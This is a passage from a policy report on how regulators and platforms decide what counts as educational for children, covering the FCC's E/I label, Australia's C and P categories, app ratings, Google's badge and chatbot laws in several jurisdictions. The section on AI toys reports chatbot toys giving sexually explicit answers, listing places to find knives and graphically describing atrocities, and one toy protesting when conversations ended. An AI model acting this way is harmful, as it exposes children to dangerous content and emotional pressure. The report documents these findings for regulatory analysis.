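The FCC's plan depended on parents noticing the E/I symbol, which marked programmes on screen as "educational and informational". At first each network designed its own symbol. ABC used a light bulb, NBC a bald head with glasses, and CBS the letters E/I in circles. Stations only had to show the symbol at the start of a programme. *TV Guide*, the main listings magazine, printed the symbol for several months, then dropped it because it cluttered the page. Schmitt reported that only one parent in seven could say what the E/I symbol meant.

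Some parents made the opposite mistake and thought unlabelled programmes had labels. In a national survey of 1,235 parents that Jordan cites, more than half of those whose children regularly watched *Oprah* or *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire* believed the programme carried an educational label for children. Parents correctly identified only a third of the labelled programmes their children watched.

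The FCC (2005) tried to fix this by requiring all broadcasters to use the same E/I symbol and keep it on the screen throughout the programme. A few years later, GAO held ten focus groups with 90 parents in five areas. Forty-four recognised the symbol, but only two knew what it meant. As GAO notes, the focus groups were too small to represent the whole country, but they gave no sign that the uniform symbol had solved the problem. The public also made little use of the other channels the FCC had set up. Station staff told GAO that people rarely asked to see the files, and the FCC rarely received complaints about content.

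When GAO explained the system to the parents, most groups said a panel of experts and others should review the programmes. Parents in all ten groups said the television industry should have little or no part in the decision because it had a conflict of interest. Some parents had assumed the label worked like a film rating. A weak label can be worse than none, because a parent who believes experts have approved a programme may let a child watch something she would otherwise refuse.

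The parents agreed much less about what counted as educational. Some named spelling, counting and science, while others mentioned reality programmes about law enforcement and teenage pregnancy. Parents in one group preferred programmes without life lessons because they wanted to teach those themselves, according to their own values. These differences support the FCC's reluctance to decide what is educational, though the same parents wanted someone other than the station to decide.

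GAO found that weekly hours of core programming rose between 1998 and 2010 in all eight markets it studied, from 56 to 323 in New York and from 11 to 19 in the Butte-Bozeman area of Montana. Hours rose mainly because digital broadcasting had multiplied the number of channels and the FCC had extended its guideline to the new ones. A few specialist stations accounted for much of the rest of the increase. One in Charleston, South Carolina, reported more than 82 hours a week, over three-quarters of its market's total. Children who liked educational television had far more to choose from, but the figures again depended on how stations classified their own programmes. Staff at some stations told GAO that quality was not a high priority when they chose core programmes and that they worried more about meeting the minimum.

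FCC officials said they had kept the definition broad because a more prescriptive one might violate the First Amendment. GAO replied that, without more specific standards, nobody could tell whether a station's compliance was "in fact meaningful". It recommended that the FCC work with the industry on voluntary guidelines for judging programmes, inform parents better, and supervise advertising on cable and satellite channels. The FCC generally agreed. According to Next TV's *FCC Revives Commercial Ad Limit Audits for Cable, Satellite*, it brought back its advertising audits, which involve measuring advertising time rather than judging programmes.

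### The 2019 changes

By then broadcast television was becoming less important to children. GAO noted that 87% of American households with a television subscribed to cable or satellite by 2007, up from 56% in 1990, and that children were watching more programmes on computers, phones and other devices. The duty to provide educational programmes did not apply to cable, satellite or these devices, so a station could fully comply and still reach few children.

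The FCC reopened the rule in 2018, when its *Children's Television Programming Rules; Modernization of Media Regulation Initiative* invited comments on the definition of core programming, the three-hour guideline and the treatment of extra digital channels. The order that followed in July 2019 relaxed many of the conditions that a clerk could check. Core programmes could start at 6 a.m. again. Stations could meet the guideline with 156 hours a year, and up to 52 of those hours could be specials or short segments instead of regular weekly programmes. They could move up to 13 hours a quarter to a secondary channel, and they no longer had to air extra hours for running such channels. They also had to report only once a year instead of every quarter. Stations were still filing annual reports under these terms in early 2025.

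After the 2019 amendments, stations still judged whether education was a significant purpose of their programmes. In the amended rule, the FCC said it would continue to rely on their good faith and review their judgement "only as a last resort". The FCC had loosened the limits on scheduling, where the 1996 rule had its clearest success, without adding an outside check on whether the programmes were educational.

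## Do expert approval and educational labels do better than self-certification?

Australia's broadcasting regulator, rather than the stations, judged whether a children's programme counted. For more than 35 years, commercial networks had to submit such programmes to the regulator before screening them, according to Children and Media Australia's *Keep the quality quotas for C and P TV programs*, a campaign page defending the system. Many of the American parents GAO interviewed wanted something similar.

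### Australia's C and P programmes

The Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), the most recent regulator to do this job, sorted programmes into P, for preschool children, and C, for older children under 14. Under ACMA's *Children's Television Standards 2009* (2009), a programme belonged to the C category only if ACMA, or somebody it appointed, had classified it there. ACMA's *Guide to the Children's Television Standards 2009* (2011) lists five criteria, and a programme had to meet all of them:

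- Its makers produced it specifically for children.
- It is entertaining.
- It has the resources for a high standard of script, cast, direction and other production elements.
- It "enhances a child's understanding and experience".
- It is appropriate for Australian children.

None of the criteria mentions education. The fourth comes closest, and it is about as vague as the FCC's phrase about furthering a child's positive development. But an Australian network had to convince an official that a programme met all five criteria before it could count the programme. *Leave It to Beaver* would probably have failed the first, because it was a sitcom for the whole family.

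ACMA based its decisions on sample episodes, or on scripts before production began. A producer could therefore get an answer before spending most of the budget, which made waiting for approval less costly.

Approved programmes counted towards a quota of 260 hours of C material and 130 hours of P material a year, two and a half times the American guideline. A separate rule required each network to show at least 96 hours of new Australian children's drama over three years, so approval alone apparently wasn't expected to produce expensive programmes. Producers cite international awards and overseas sales as evidence of the system's achievements. These suggest some of the programmes were very good, but nobody seems to have rated a whole season of them as the Annenberg researchers did in Philadelphia.

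The quotas ended after 2020. According to ACMA's *Explanatory Statement* (2020), the communications minister directed ACMA in November 2020 to "reduce and simplify" the networks' obligations. Since January 2021, each network has had to earn 250 points a year from new Australian programmes. It can choose any mix of drama, children's programmes, films and documentaries, with a cap on points for documentaries and no minimum for children's programmes. Mumbrella's *Government scraps children's content quotas in revamp of commercial TV regulations* describes the change as part of a wider overhaul of television regulation.

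Seven was already ignoring the old rule in 2020. It showed only 87 of the required 260 hours of children's programmes that year, while Nine showed 267, according to B&T's *Networks fail to meet quotas on children's and Australian content*.

The government kept the five criteria, which suggests it objected more to the quota than to the test. ACMA (2020) expected to hand classification over to the industry eventually, but it still classifies programmes itself. Children's programmes other than drama must have a C or P classification to earn points.

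The Australian scheme could stop a network from counting an unsuitable programme towards its quota, but it could not make the network want to show a good one. A purpose rule for AI would bar unapproved products altogether, so companies would have more reason to seek approval and to fight a refusal.

### Apps sold as educational

App stores list far more products than any television regulator has had to classify, and developers choose the category for their own apps. *How educational are "educational" apps for young children?* (Meyer, Zosh and colleagues, 2021) tested how reliable the education label was before chatbots became common. The sample included 50 popular apps from the education section of Google's store, 50 from Apple's, and the 24 educational apps that children in a separate preschool study used most.

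Two researchers played each app for about 20 minutes and gave it from 0 to 3 points on each of four criteria:

- **Active learning:** the child has to think, as opposed to tapping the screen to see what happens.
- **Engagement:** sounds, rewards and advertisements support the lesson and don't distract from it.
- **Meaningful learning:** the lesson connects with the child's life.
- **Social interaction:** the child plays with another person, or with a character who responds.

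Of the 124 apps, 72 (58%) scored 4 or less out of 12, which the researchers classed as lower quality. Only seven scored above 8. In one app, *Baby Phone*, tapping buttons played sounds and nursery songs that had no connection with how a telephone works. Half of the paid apps were in the lower-quality group, compared with 64% of the free ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

The scores measure the apps' design, and the researchers did not test whether children learned anything. The fourth criterion also lowered the totals, because 87% of the apps scored 0 or 1 on it. A good arithmetic app for a child working alone would lose points on that criterion.

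That criterion would cause a different problem with AI. An app could earn two points if its character seemed to understand the child, because research suggests that children learn more from characters they feel attached to. A chatbot can seem to understand a child far better than a cartoon character can, so the scheme would give a talking toy credit for the kind of attachment that campaigners against companion chatbots most want to prevent.

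Later studies also found many weak apps. The Conversation's *How to choose educational apps for pre-school children* reports a survey of 44 of the most popular apps for children up to five, most of which scored low for educational potential. In a larger and more recent study, speech pathologists appraised 309 apps that claimed to teach phonics and related early reading skills. They recommended 85 and rated almost one in five as poor, according to Flinders University's *Kids' reading apps failing to deliver educational value* (2025). About half were neither recommended nor rated as poor. Education Matters' *Are kids' reading apps failing to deliver educational value?* reports that experts called for more robust certification in response.

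### Google's teacher-approved badge

Since 2020, Google's app store has given some children's apps a "Teacher Approved" badge. Once an app complies with Google's policies for family apps, its developer can ask for a quality assessment. Teachers and "children's education and media specialists" rate the app on its design, appeal, enrichment, age suitability, advertising and in-app purchases, according to Google's *Build Teacher Approved apps*. An approved app can appear in the store's children's section.

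An app doesn't have to be educational to get Google's "Teacher Approved" badge. Zomer and Kerssens (2025), in *Educational legitimacy in the platform economy*, reviewed Google's course for developers and found no concrete criteria for judging education except "enrichment", which the course vaguely described as promoting healthy development. American stations used much the same standard to defend *The Jetsons*. Yet Zomer told EducationHQ, in *Google's 'teacher approved' badge on kids' apps is problematic*, that the course also mentions assessing apps for educational impact, without explaining how anyone measures it.

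Developers had listed several apps with Google's "Teacher Approved" badge as entertainment or action games, according to *Should We Trust "Teacher-Approved" EdTech Apps?*, a newsletter from a group that itself evaluates educational products. It is not clear who the reviewers are or how many of them are teachers, according to The Conversation's *Google promotes 'teacher approved' apps for kids. Here's what parents should know*.

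Zomer and Kerssens also interviewed five people who worked for developers of children's apps. All five thought some badged apps weren't good enough, and they complained that Google gave no feedback when it rejected an app. Five interviews can't show how common these problems are, and a developer may have its own reasons to criticise a rival's badge. But one interviewee said that no parents read the research, while many will trust an app because it has a little badge, which fits the American experience with the E/I symbol.

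Google calls the badge an editorial programme for finding good children's apps, and a playful app can be a good one. The badge becomes a problem if parents or lawmakers treat it as proof that an app is educational. Google also has an interest in approving apps, because it takes 15% of subscriptions and in-app purchases. Nobody seems to have compared what children learn from badged and unbadged apps.

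### Learning toys and AI-made lessons

The educational label now appears on AI toys that hold open-ended conversations. In December 2026 Amazon began removing most children's chatbot toys from its store. Some had been sold as learning toys or as an alternative to screen time, and were listed for ages three and up, according to KQED's *Amazon Unlists Most AI Chatbot Toys Over Child Safety Concerns*.

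The removals followed tests of seven chatbot toys by the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group. Two of the toys, a panda and a bunny, gave sexually explicit answers and told researchers where to find dangerous objects. The panda gave them a ten-point list of places to look for knives (Daily Voice (2026), *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests*). NBC News easily got a plush cat to describe historical atrocities in graphic detail (Tangermann (2026), *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of "Chucky"-Like Incidents*). In a January 2026 assessment, Common Sense Media judged more than a quarter of AI toys' responses unsuitable for children (Carley (2026), *Child advocacy groups urge major retailers to stop AI toy sales*).

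Part of the explanation is that a toy company can easily rent a general-purpose model. Da Costa reports in *20+ "Kids" Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT* that PIRG found more than 20 toys running on models whose makers did not intend them for children, and that PIRG's researchers built their own teddy-bear chatbots in 15 minutes.

The Miko 3, a robot for children aged five to ten, shows how hard it can be to sort AI toys by purpose. Its maker calls it "an educational robot", and it does give lessons. It also tells stories and holds open-ended conversations, and the company markets it as a "companion" that helps children express their feelings, according to *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026). It may be both an educational robot and a companion. The company also points to a certificate, but it covers children's privacy, not teaching. Miko did comparatively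 well in PIRG's tests, and parents can switch its chatbot off completely.

All these tests were about safety. They show that some companies sold unsafe toys to young children, including toys described as educational, but they didn't measure how much the toys taught.

The failure to teach is easier to see in AI-made videos. Dana Suskind, a surgeon who runs an early-learning research centre at the University of Chicago, gives examples in *Parental controls are not the answer to the AI slop*, a May 2026 opinion article in the Fort Worth Star-Telegram. A video about vowels shows consonants, and one about the American states includes "Ribio Island" and "Conmecticut". The titles and opening scenes often make these videos look like lessons. YouTube closed six channels after an investigation. Its rules require creators to disclose AI only in content that appears realistic, so a cartoon about the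 alphabet may need no disclosure.

A reviewer could check the video about the states against a map and reject it within a minute, and few parents would object. But reviewers would struggle to keep up with YouTube, where people upload 500 hours of video every minute, according to the research institute SRI International. SRI has built software that looks for videos matching early mathematics and literacy standards. Such software could make a first selection, but a video can match a standard on vowels and still teach them incorrectly.

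### Cost, consistency and quality

The table compares these schemes with the American label. Its quality figures come from different scales, so they can't show that apps were worse than television.

| Scheme | Who decides | Cost and delay | Consistency | Evidence on quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American E/I label | The station | Cheap, with no wait | Each station uses its own judgement | Annenberg raters put 21% to 26% of episodes in the lowest group |
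| Australian C and P categories | The regulator | Officials review each application, and producers wait for an answer | One body applies five written criteria | Awards and exports, but no comparable ratings |
| "Education" section of an app store | The developer | Cheap, with little or no wait | Each developer uses its own judgement | Meyer and colleagues classed 58% of apps as lower quality |
| Google's badge | Reviewers working with Google | Google reviews apps whose developers ask | Vague criteria for enrichment | Five developers doubted some badged apps |
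| Independent expert ratings | Researchers or speech pathologists | About 20 minutes per rater for each app in the 2021 study | Good on distractions, weaker on meaning | They separate strong designs from weak ones |

Meyer and colleagues also measured how closely their raters agreed, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.95 on distractions such as advertisements, but only 0.66 on whether the learning was meaningful. Even trained raters who had discussed the criteria at length found the educational question the hardest. An expert panel would face the same difficulty, and companies could point to its inconsistent decisions.

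The workload looks more manageable. Meyer and colleagues thought it impractical to rate hundreds of apps at 20 minutes each, which is true for a small research team. But the stores offer about 9,000 apps that claim to teach early reading, and two raters could each play them all in a combined 6,000 hours or so, roughly three years of full-time work for one person. A national regulator could handle that, even if training, disputes and paperwork tripled the hours. Repeating the work whenever a product changed would be much harder.

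The one clear advantage of outside approval over self-certification is that someone with no financial interest in a product can reject it before it counts as educational. The value of this check depends on the criteria. Google's reviewers may be excellent teachers, but a badge for "enriching" apps doesn't show parents which ones teach reading.

### Products that change after approval

Sampling worked reasonably well for television because later episodes of a series usually resemble the first few. But ACMA warned that it couldn't tell from samples whether every episode would keep advertisements separate from the programme. Its standards also covered provisional classification and how long a classification lasted (ACMA, 2014).

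Apps were already less predictable. Two of Meyer's researchers could play the same app and see different advertisements, depending on the time of day and how long they played. An app that streams other people's videos is even less predictable, because reviewers can't watch videos that haven't been uploaded yet.

An AI product can change in more ways. Suppose a panel carefully tests and approves Fraction Friend, the hypothetical mathematics tutor. The company might later rewrite the tutor's standing instructions to make it chattier, or the model maker might replace the underlying model. Even if the product stays the same, a child may raise topics the panel never tested. In PIRG's tests, the safety filters on the panda and the bunny became less reliable as conversations went on, so a 20-minute review could miss the worst answers.

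A classification based on samples is therefore much less informative for a chatbot than for a television series. An approval would have to cover a particular version of the product, and the company would have to apply again when it made a significant change.

Amazon now requires brands that sell AI toys to get its approval and meet extra safety and privacy requirements. Fairplay, an advocacy group that had called for the removals, told Giella that it was still unclear how the approval would work and that Amazon had missed a few toys. AI companions marketed to adults also stayed on sale, so a company could try to avoid the requirements by changing the stated age on its listing.

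Retesting can help a company too. PIRG found that the Miko 3 was less likely than in earlier tests to protest when researchers ended a conversation. A regulator that had refused to approve the toy because of its earlier behaviour would have needed to reconsider.

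## How do current laws define a chatbot by its purpose?

New York and California laws restrict chatbots broadly and then exempt some of them, often because of what the chatbot is for, such as customer service. These exemptions show how legislators have tried to define a chatbot's purpose. Neither state has a body like ACMA to sort children's chatbots into approved categories.

This section compares the laws using an invented product called Ask Mr Lincoln, a history tutor for thirteen-year-olds that a small company has built on a rented general-purpose model. It speaks in the first person as Abraham Lincoln, explains why he issued the Emancipation Proclamation and tells pupils how he grieved when his son Willie died. It also sets quizzes on the Civil War and remembers between sessions which battles a pupil mixes up. Most parents would probably call it educational.

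### New York's twelve banned features

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's new chatbot law, *S. 9051--B* (New York State Senate, 2026), on 28 October 2026. It covers any generative AI system that people can talk or write to and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", even if the company doesn't market it as a friend. Brinsa (2026), in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, concludes that the law can apply to general-purpose assistants, but Bot Mutiny (2026), in *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors*, found no ruling that settles the point.

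Operators may not offer under-18s a design feature that, at any point in a conversation, does one of twelve things:

- suggests that the chatbot is a human person or character, is alive or feels human emotions
- claims a personal or professional relationship with the user, or a position of authority
- presents output as the chatbot's own opinions or emotional appeals, even if the user asked for them
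- flatters the user
- raises the user's emotions without being asked
- uses health or personal information from an earlier session or from more than twelve hours before
- deceives minors about the chatbot being a machine
- simulates companionship in some other way that the attorney general lists in regulations
- promotes or facilitates suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug and alcohol abuse
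- encourages secrecy, isolation or avoiding professional help
- puts engagement ahead of the chatbot's safety guardrails
- produces or facilitates sexually explicit material

Operators must also withhold these features from anyone whose age they haven't checked, so an adult gets the child's version until the check is done. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

Because this is a feature rule, a chatbot's purpose matters only if it has at least one of the twelve features.

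Ask Mr Lincoln has several of the banned features. When it tells a pupil "I grieved for Willie", it suggests that it is a human with emotions. The ban expressly covers fictional characters as well as real people, and it has no exception for role-play that everyone knows is role-play. If a pupil asks what Mr Lincoln thinks of slavery, the answer takes the form of a personal opinion. Calling itself the pupil's tutor might also count as claiming a professional relationship.

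New York probably allows a tutoring chatbot to remember only a pupil's wrong answers. The state restricts the use of remembered information about a child's health, well-being or "matters personal to the user", and a mistake such as confusing Antietam with Gettysburg hardly seems to fit that description. Remembering that the pupil has dyslexia would be riskier. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, nevertheless warned that the bill's restrictions would "effectively eliminate" tutoring that adapts to the pupil.

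The company could avoid most of the legal trouble by rewriting the tutor in the third person. The tutor could lawfully say "Lincoln grieved for Willie", but probably not "I grieved for Willie". The change would keep the history lesson but might remove what made a thirteen-year-old want to open the app.

### Who escapes the New York ban

The bans don't apply to a chatbot that an operator offers "solely" for one of these purposes:

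- customer service, or information about a business's products and services
- "efficiency improvements or research or technical assistance"
- a business's internal purposes or its employees' productivity

For everything except internal business use, the chatbot must also be "unable to respond on topics outside of the specified purpose".

Education isn't on the list, so a tutoring company would have to argue that its product falls under the second item. A chatbot that helps a pupil find sources for an essay could plausibly claim to give research assistance. Fraction Friend, the hypothetical mathematics tutor, would have a harder time qualifying, because giving hints before answers makes homework slower. A chatbot that simply writes out the answers does improve efficiency, so the wording tends to favour it over the tutor, which legislators can't have intended.

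A tutor that fitted the category would still have to meet both conditions. "Solely" would exclude an app sold as both a tutor and a study buddy. "Unable" is stricter still, because it requires more than telling the chatbot to decline requests outside its assigned purpose. Fraction Friend would fail this condition if a persistent child could get it to write a love poem.

However, there is no limit on how broad the "specified purpose" can be. An operator could specify "research", and a child could word almost any question as a research question, including one about how people get over a break-up. A general assistant could then satisfy the condition because no topic would fall outside its purpose. An enforcer would presumably reject this argument, but the FCC's 1991 definition had the same weakness.

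A company can gain a lot from the exemption because it lifts all twelve bans at once. An exempt Ask Mr Lincoln could continue to speak as Lincoln, which seems harmless, but S9051B would also no longer stop it from encouraging a child to keep secrets from adults. Legislators could have exempted narrow educational products from only the bans on human-like behaviour.

### How the exemption changed

New York's 2025 companion law used a much easier test. Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* (2025) explains that an AI companion under that law simulates a sustained human relationship by remembering past interactions, asking unprompted emotional questions and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. The law, as published on the New York State Senate site, excluded any system "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency improvements, research or technical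 assistance. A company could use its design documents and advertising to support its case for this exclusion.

An earlier version of the new law, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--A* (2026), lacked that exclusion. It covered every "advanced chatbot" except those for customer service and internal use. The Business Council of New York State objected in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that this would cover tutoring and homework tools used in schools and libraries.

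The final version restored the purposes of efficiency, research and technical assistance, but replaced "primarily designed and marketed" with "solely" and "unable to respond". It also copied only part of the 2025 definition of an AI companion, leaving out the paragraph of exclusions. A company whose marketing keeps it outside the 2025 law therefore can't rely on that marketing in 2027.

The exemption for internal use also became narrower. The earlier version named state and local government agencies, so a public school district might have argued that its classroom chatbot served an internal purpose. The final version names only a "business entity", which might help a private school more than a public one, though teaching pupils may not count as an internal purpose for either.

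The best-supported start date for the law is 1 January 2027, but it may not be final. The law's text gives that date, as do Yanes's *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (2026), ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) and LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. Bot Mutiny found a news report that gave 1 June 2027, and the governor's press release gave only "the coming months". The 180-day delay in the earlier version doesn't explain the June date, because the law would then have started in late April. Bot Mutiny cautions that the governor's approval memo may change the date, and New York governors do sometimes sign a bill after agreeing amendments with the legislature.

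### California and "social needs"

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, defines a companion chatbot mainly by what it can do. To qualify, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 22601*, a system must give "adaptive, human-like responses" and be "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by showing human-like features and being able to sustain a relationship over several interactions. A chatbot may therefore qualify even if the company that built it didn't intend it to be a companion. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims advises that, outside the exemptions, a chatbot's purpose doesn't determine whether it is a companion. The firm expects a growing share of chatbots to meet the definition as AI improves.

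The law excludes three groups of products, whose wording the law firm Sidley reproduces:

- **Business and technical bots:** these are bots "used only for" customer service, business operations, "productivity and analysis related to source information", internal research or technical assistance.
- **Video-game bots:** such a bot must keep to the game, and it must be unable to discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit material or to maintain a dialogue on other topics.
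- **Voice-command speakers:** the device must not sustain a relationship across interactions or produce output likely to stir the user's emotions.

An earlier version of the bill excluded only customer-service bots, according to a 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Before passing the bill, legislators added exclusions for games, speakers and several business uses, but not for tutors. A homework helper that answers questions about a chapter the pupil has uploaded might qualify as "analysis related to source information", though that phrase appears in a list of business uses. The exclusion also depends on how people use the bot, because the bot must be "used only for" the listed purposes. If some pupils confide in the homework helper, it is hard to argue that it is used only for analysis.

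SB 1119, officially called Adam's Law, keeps SB 243's definition but adds much heavier duties. Governor Newsom approved it on 10 September 2026, and most of the duties begin on 1 July 2027. According to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), operators that let children use their companion chatbots will have to assess risks, undergo independent audits and limit what the chatbots do. By default, a child will get at most one hour per session and two hours a day, with no persistent memory of earlier conversations, and only a parent can change these settings. A tutor that counts as a companion would have to follow the same rules.

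Under SB 1119, a "postsecondary educational institution", such as a college, isn't an operator when it offers a companion chatbot "exclusively for use in educational settings". Schools have no such exemption, so a seventeen-year-old could use a chatbot free of these restrictions through her college but not through her high school. Legislators may have exempted colleges because most of their students are adults. The exemption applies only to the college, so a company that sells the same chatbot directly to students isn't covered.

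The only other reference to education is in the definition of persistent memory, which lets operators keep information needed to "enable user preferences, including, but not limited to, educational settings". The phrase "educational settings" plainly means places in the college exemption, but in a clause about preferences it could also mean adjustable options, such as a pupil's reading level. If so, a tutoring chatbot could store the reading level without a parent's permission, but it is unclear whether it could also store the pupil's wrong answers from the day before.

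Whether Ask Mr Lincoln counts as a companion under California law depends largely on what it remembers and how it behaves toward pupils. It certainly gives human-like responses, and it could probably sustain a relationship if it greets a pupil by name each evening and continues their last conversation. If the chatbot forgets everything after each lesson, the company has a better case that it can't sustain one.

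Turning the tutor into a video game wouldn't necessarily exempt it. Lincoln suffered from severe melancholy, and a bot that could discuss this could discuss mental health, which the exclusion for games doesn't allow. The company could qualify for the exclusion by leaving out his melancholy, but the history would be less complete.

If the tutor counts as a companion, SB 1119 requires "reasonable measures" to prevent it from claiming to be human or "capable of emotion". The reference to emotion was apparently added late, because the July summary in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) mentions only claims to be sentient, conscious or human. "I grieved for Willie" is therefore a problem in California too, but the company could argue that regular notices, clear role-play and a narrow script are reasonable measures, a defence that New York's wording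 doesn't offer. California also restricts only "excessive" praise that is out of proportion to the context, so there is less legal risk in having Mr Lincoln congratulate a pupil on a good essay.

### Australia's "sole or primary purpose"

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required covered social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. The Online Safety (Age-Restricted Social Media Platforms) Rules 2025 exempt services whose "sole or primary purpose" is to support users' education, with similar exemptions for health, messaging and online games. For services that help schools communicate with pupils and families, this need only be "a significant purpose", the same phrase the FCC chose for children's television.

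The Australian government first planned to exempt YouTube by name, largely because of its value for education and health. Rival platforms objected. In June 2025 the eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, advised against the exemption, citing a survey in which children named YouTube more often than any other platform as a place they had seen harmful content. The government dropped the exemption the following month. YouTube maintained that it was a video-sharing service rather than social media.

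The exemption requires education to be a platform's main purpose. Many children learn from the enormous number of lessons on YouTube, but education is one of many purposes there. The regulator put YouTube on its list of restricted platforms and left Google Classroom and YouTube Kids off it. ChatGPT also has many purposes, though pupils do a great deal of homework with it.

When YouTube failed the test in Australia, children lost less than they would if a chatbot failed a purpose test for AI. They could still watch YouTube without an account, and teachers could still show its videos in class. Children have no similar way to keep using a chatbot that the law bars altogether.

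The Australian exemption's "primary" is also less strict than New York's "solely". A tutoring chatbot that sometimes chats about football could still be primarily educational, and the exemption doesn't require it to be unable to discuss other subjects. But someone has to weigh all the uses of a service and decide which is the main one.

The present form of Ask Mr Lincoln wouldn't need the education exemption, because the Australian law covers services that enable social interaction between two or more users, and a pupil alone with a chatbot is only one user. If the company added a forum where classmates could post and reply, the law might apply, but the company would have a strong claim to the exemption.

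### The European Union, China and the US Congress

The European Union's AI Act defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions of use, as stated in the provider's instructions, sales material, public statements and technical documents. The test therefore depends mostly on how the provider describes its product, although a company that tells regulators one thing and advertises another creates evidence against itself. Providers of high-risk systems must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse.

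An educational purpose can add duties under the AI Act. The high-risk category includes systems intended to evaluate learning outcomes in schools, including when the results are used to steer a pupil's learning. The Ask Mr Lincoln tutor is probably outside this category if the company sells it for conversation practice at home, but probably inside if the company sells the quizzes to schools to assess pupils and choose their next lessons. A European company therefore has a reason to understate its product's educational value, the opposite of the incentive American television stations had.

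China's proposed approach resembled California's more than Europe's. In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for services that both simulate human personality, thinking and communication and interact emotionally with users. Services offering emotional companionship to minors would have needed a guardian's explicit consent. Ask Mr Lincoln is designed to simulate a personality, so the draft would have covered it if an account of a father's grief counts as emotional interaction with the pupil.

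U.S. states have been much more active than Congress. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot bills introduced in the states that year. The Forum describes the GUARD Act, introduced in the Senate in October 2025, as combining disclosure requirements with a ban on AI companions for minors. The bill has an exception for chatbots limited to a few subjects.

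As introduced, the GUARD Act defined a companion as a chatbot designed to encourage or facilitate simulated friendship, therapy or other interpersonal or emotional interaction. A conversation with a simulated Lincoln could easily count as interpersonal interaction. Under the exception, though, Ask Mr Lincoln could stay in character if the company managed to keep its conversations about the Civil War.

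### Declaration, design, capability and use

The table sorts the main clauses by the evidence each one calls for. Several combine two tests.

| Clause | Main test | Ask Mr Lincoln |
|---|---|---|
| New York 2025: "primarily designed and marketed" for research or technical assistance | Declaration and design | Arguable, with helpful marketing |
| New York S9051B: offered "solely" for a listed purpose and "unable to respond" outside it | Declaration and capability | Doubtful, since education isn't listed |
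| California SB 243: "capable of meeting a user's social needs" | Capability | Probably a companion if it remembers pupils |
| California SB 243: bots "used only for" business and technical purposes | Use | Unlikely to be excluded |
| California SB 1119: colleges' chatbots "exclusively for use in educational settings" | Use, and who provides it | Exempt from a college, but not from a school |
| Australia: "sole or primary purpose" of supporting education | Design and use, weighed together | Outside the law unless pupils can interact |
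| EU AI Act: "intended purpose" | Declaration | High-risk if sold to schools for assessment |
| GUARD Act as introduced: designed to simulate relationships, with narrow chatbots left out | Design and capability | Probably a companion unless it stays on topic |

None of the clauses depends on a chatbot's actual effect. A tutoring chatbot can meet all of them even if its students learn nothing, and teaching algebra well does not help a general chatbot meet any of them.

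The 2026 New York law shows why legislators might start to define a chatbot by what it can do rather than by what its company says it is for. A company can satisfy "designed and marketed" with a carefully worded advertisement, as television stations satisfied the FCC with a careful description of *The Jetsons*. But if a company claims that its chatbot is unable to leave its subject, an official can test the claim by trying to lead the chatbot off topic. One clear failure is enough to disprove the claim, although the chatbot could refuse a hundred times without proving it.

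Capability tests also become stricter as the underlying models improve, without any change in the law. A more fluent model is better at meeting a child's social needs, so it is more likely to count as a companion under California's law. It can also discuss more subjects, so a tutoring company in New York has more to block. The company could lose its exemption when the model maker releases an upgrade, even if the company hasn't changed its own instructions to the model.

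## How do approved lists of AI tools work in schools?

Schools have always chosen which books and software their pupils use, so an approved list of AI tools is less unusual in a school than in a state law. China has made such lists national policy. New York City has approved five tools for high schools, and Los Angeles let older pupils use approved tools until it suspended their access in September 2026.

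### China's local whitelists

The Chinese Ministry of Education's *Guide to Using Generative Artificial Intelligence in Primary and Secondary Schools* (2025) asks education departments to keep a "dynamic" whitelist of the AI tools that schools in their area can use. It also asks them to write data security rules and set up ethical reviews, so tools presumably have to meet those requirements to be listed. But the guide sets no criteria for the list itself, so one department could require evidence that pupils learn more with a tool while another checks only where the company stores their data.

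The limits by age are clearer. Primary pupils may not use open-ended content generation on their own, though their teachers may use it as a classroom aid. Pupils in grades 7 to 9 may analyse the logic of AI-written text, and older pupils may explore more freely. A visitor to the classroom could check most of these limits without judging whether the AI's output was educational. The boundary is less clear for another use in the guide, in which younger children talk to characters from traditional and revolutionary culture in AI-generated picture books.

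The guide's approved purposes for pupils are personalised learning, interactive exploration, reading, accessibility and mental health. For mental health, pupils may confide in an AI assistant about distress such as anxiety over their studies and receive "emotional comfort", provided teachers and parents guide and supervise them. Many American campaigners want to keep children away from this kind of conversation. The guide is stricter with teachers in one respect. The People's Daily's *China issues guidelines to promote AI education in primary and secondary schools* (2025) reports that they may not rely directly on AI to answer pupils' questions.

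It is much less clear how the local lists work in practice, including which tools departments have refused. Even when a tool is approved, a school may not be able to afford it or may lack the computers to run it. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Education Experiment* reports that local governments pay about 85% of the cost of public education, and that the ministry's May 2025 white paper on AI in education came with no funding. One school paid the company iFlytek about $254,000 for a full set of classroom software in 2022, while rural schools were short of 8.5 million computers, according to a 2024 review.

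ChinaTalk also describes a primary school in Chengdu that uses cameras to record pupils' expressions and judge how well they are paying attention. A technology company's white paper presents this as a success. A rule limiting AI to educational purposes would probably allow these cameras, so it would not screen out every use that parents might object to.

### New York City's five tools

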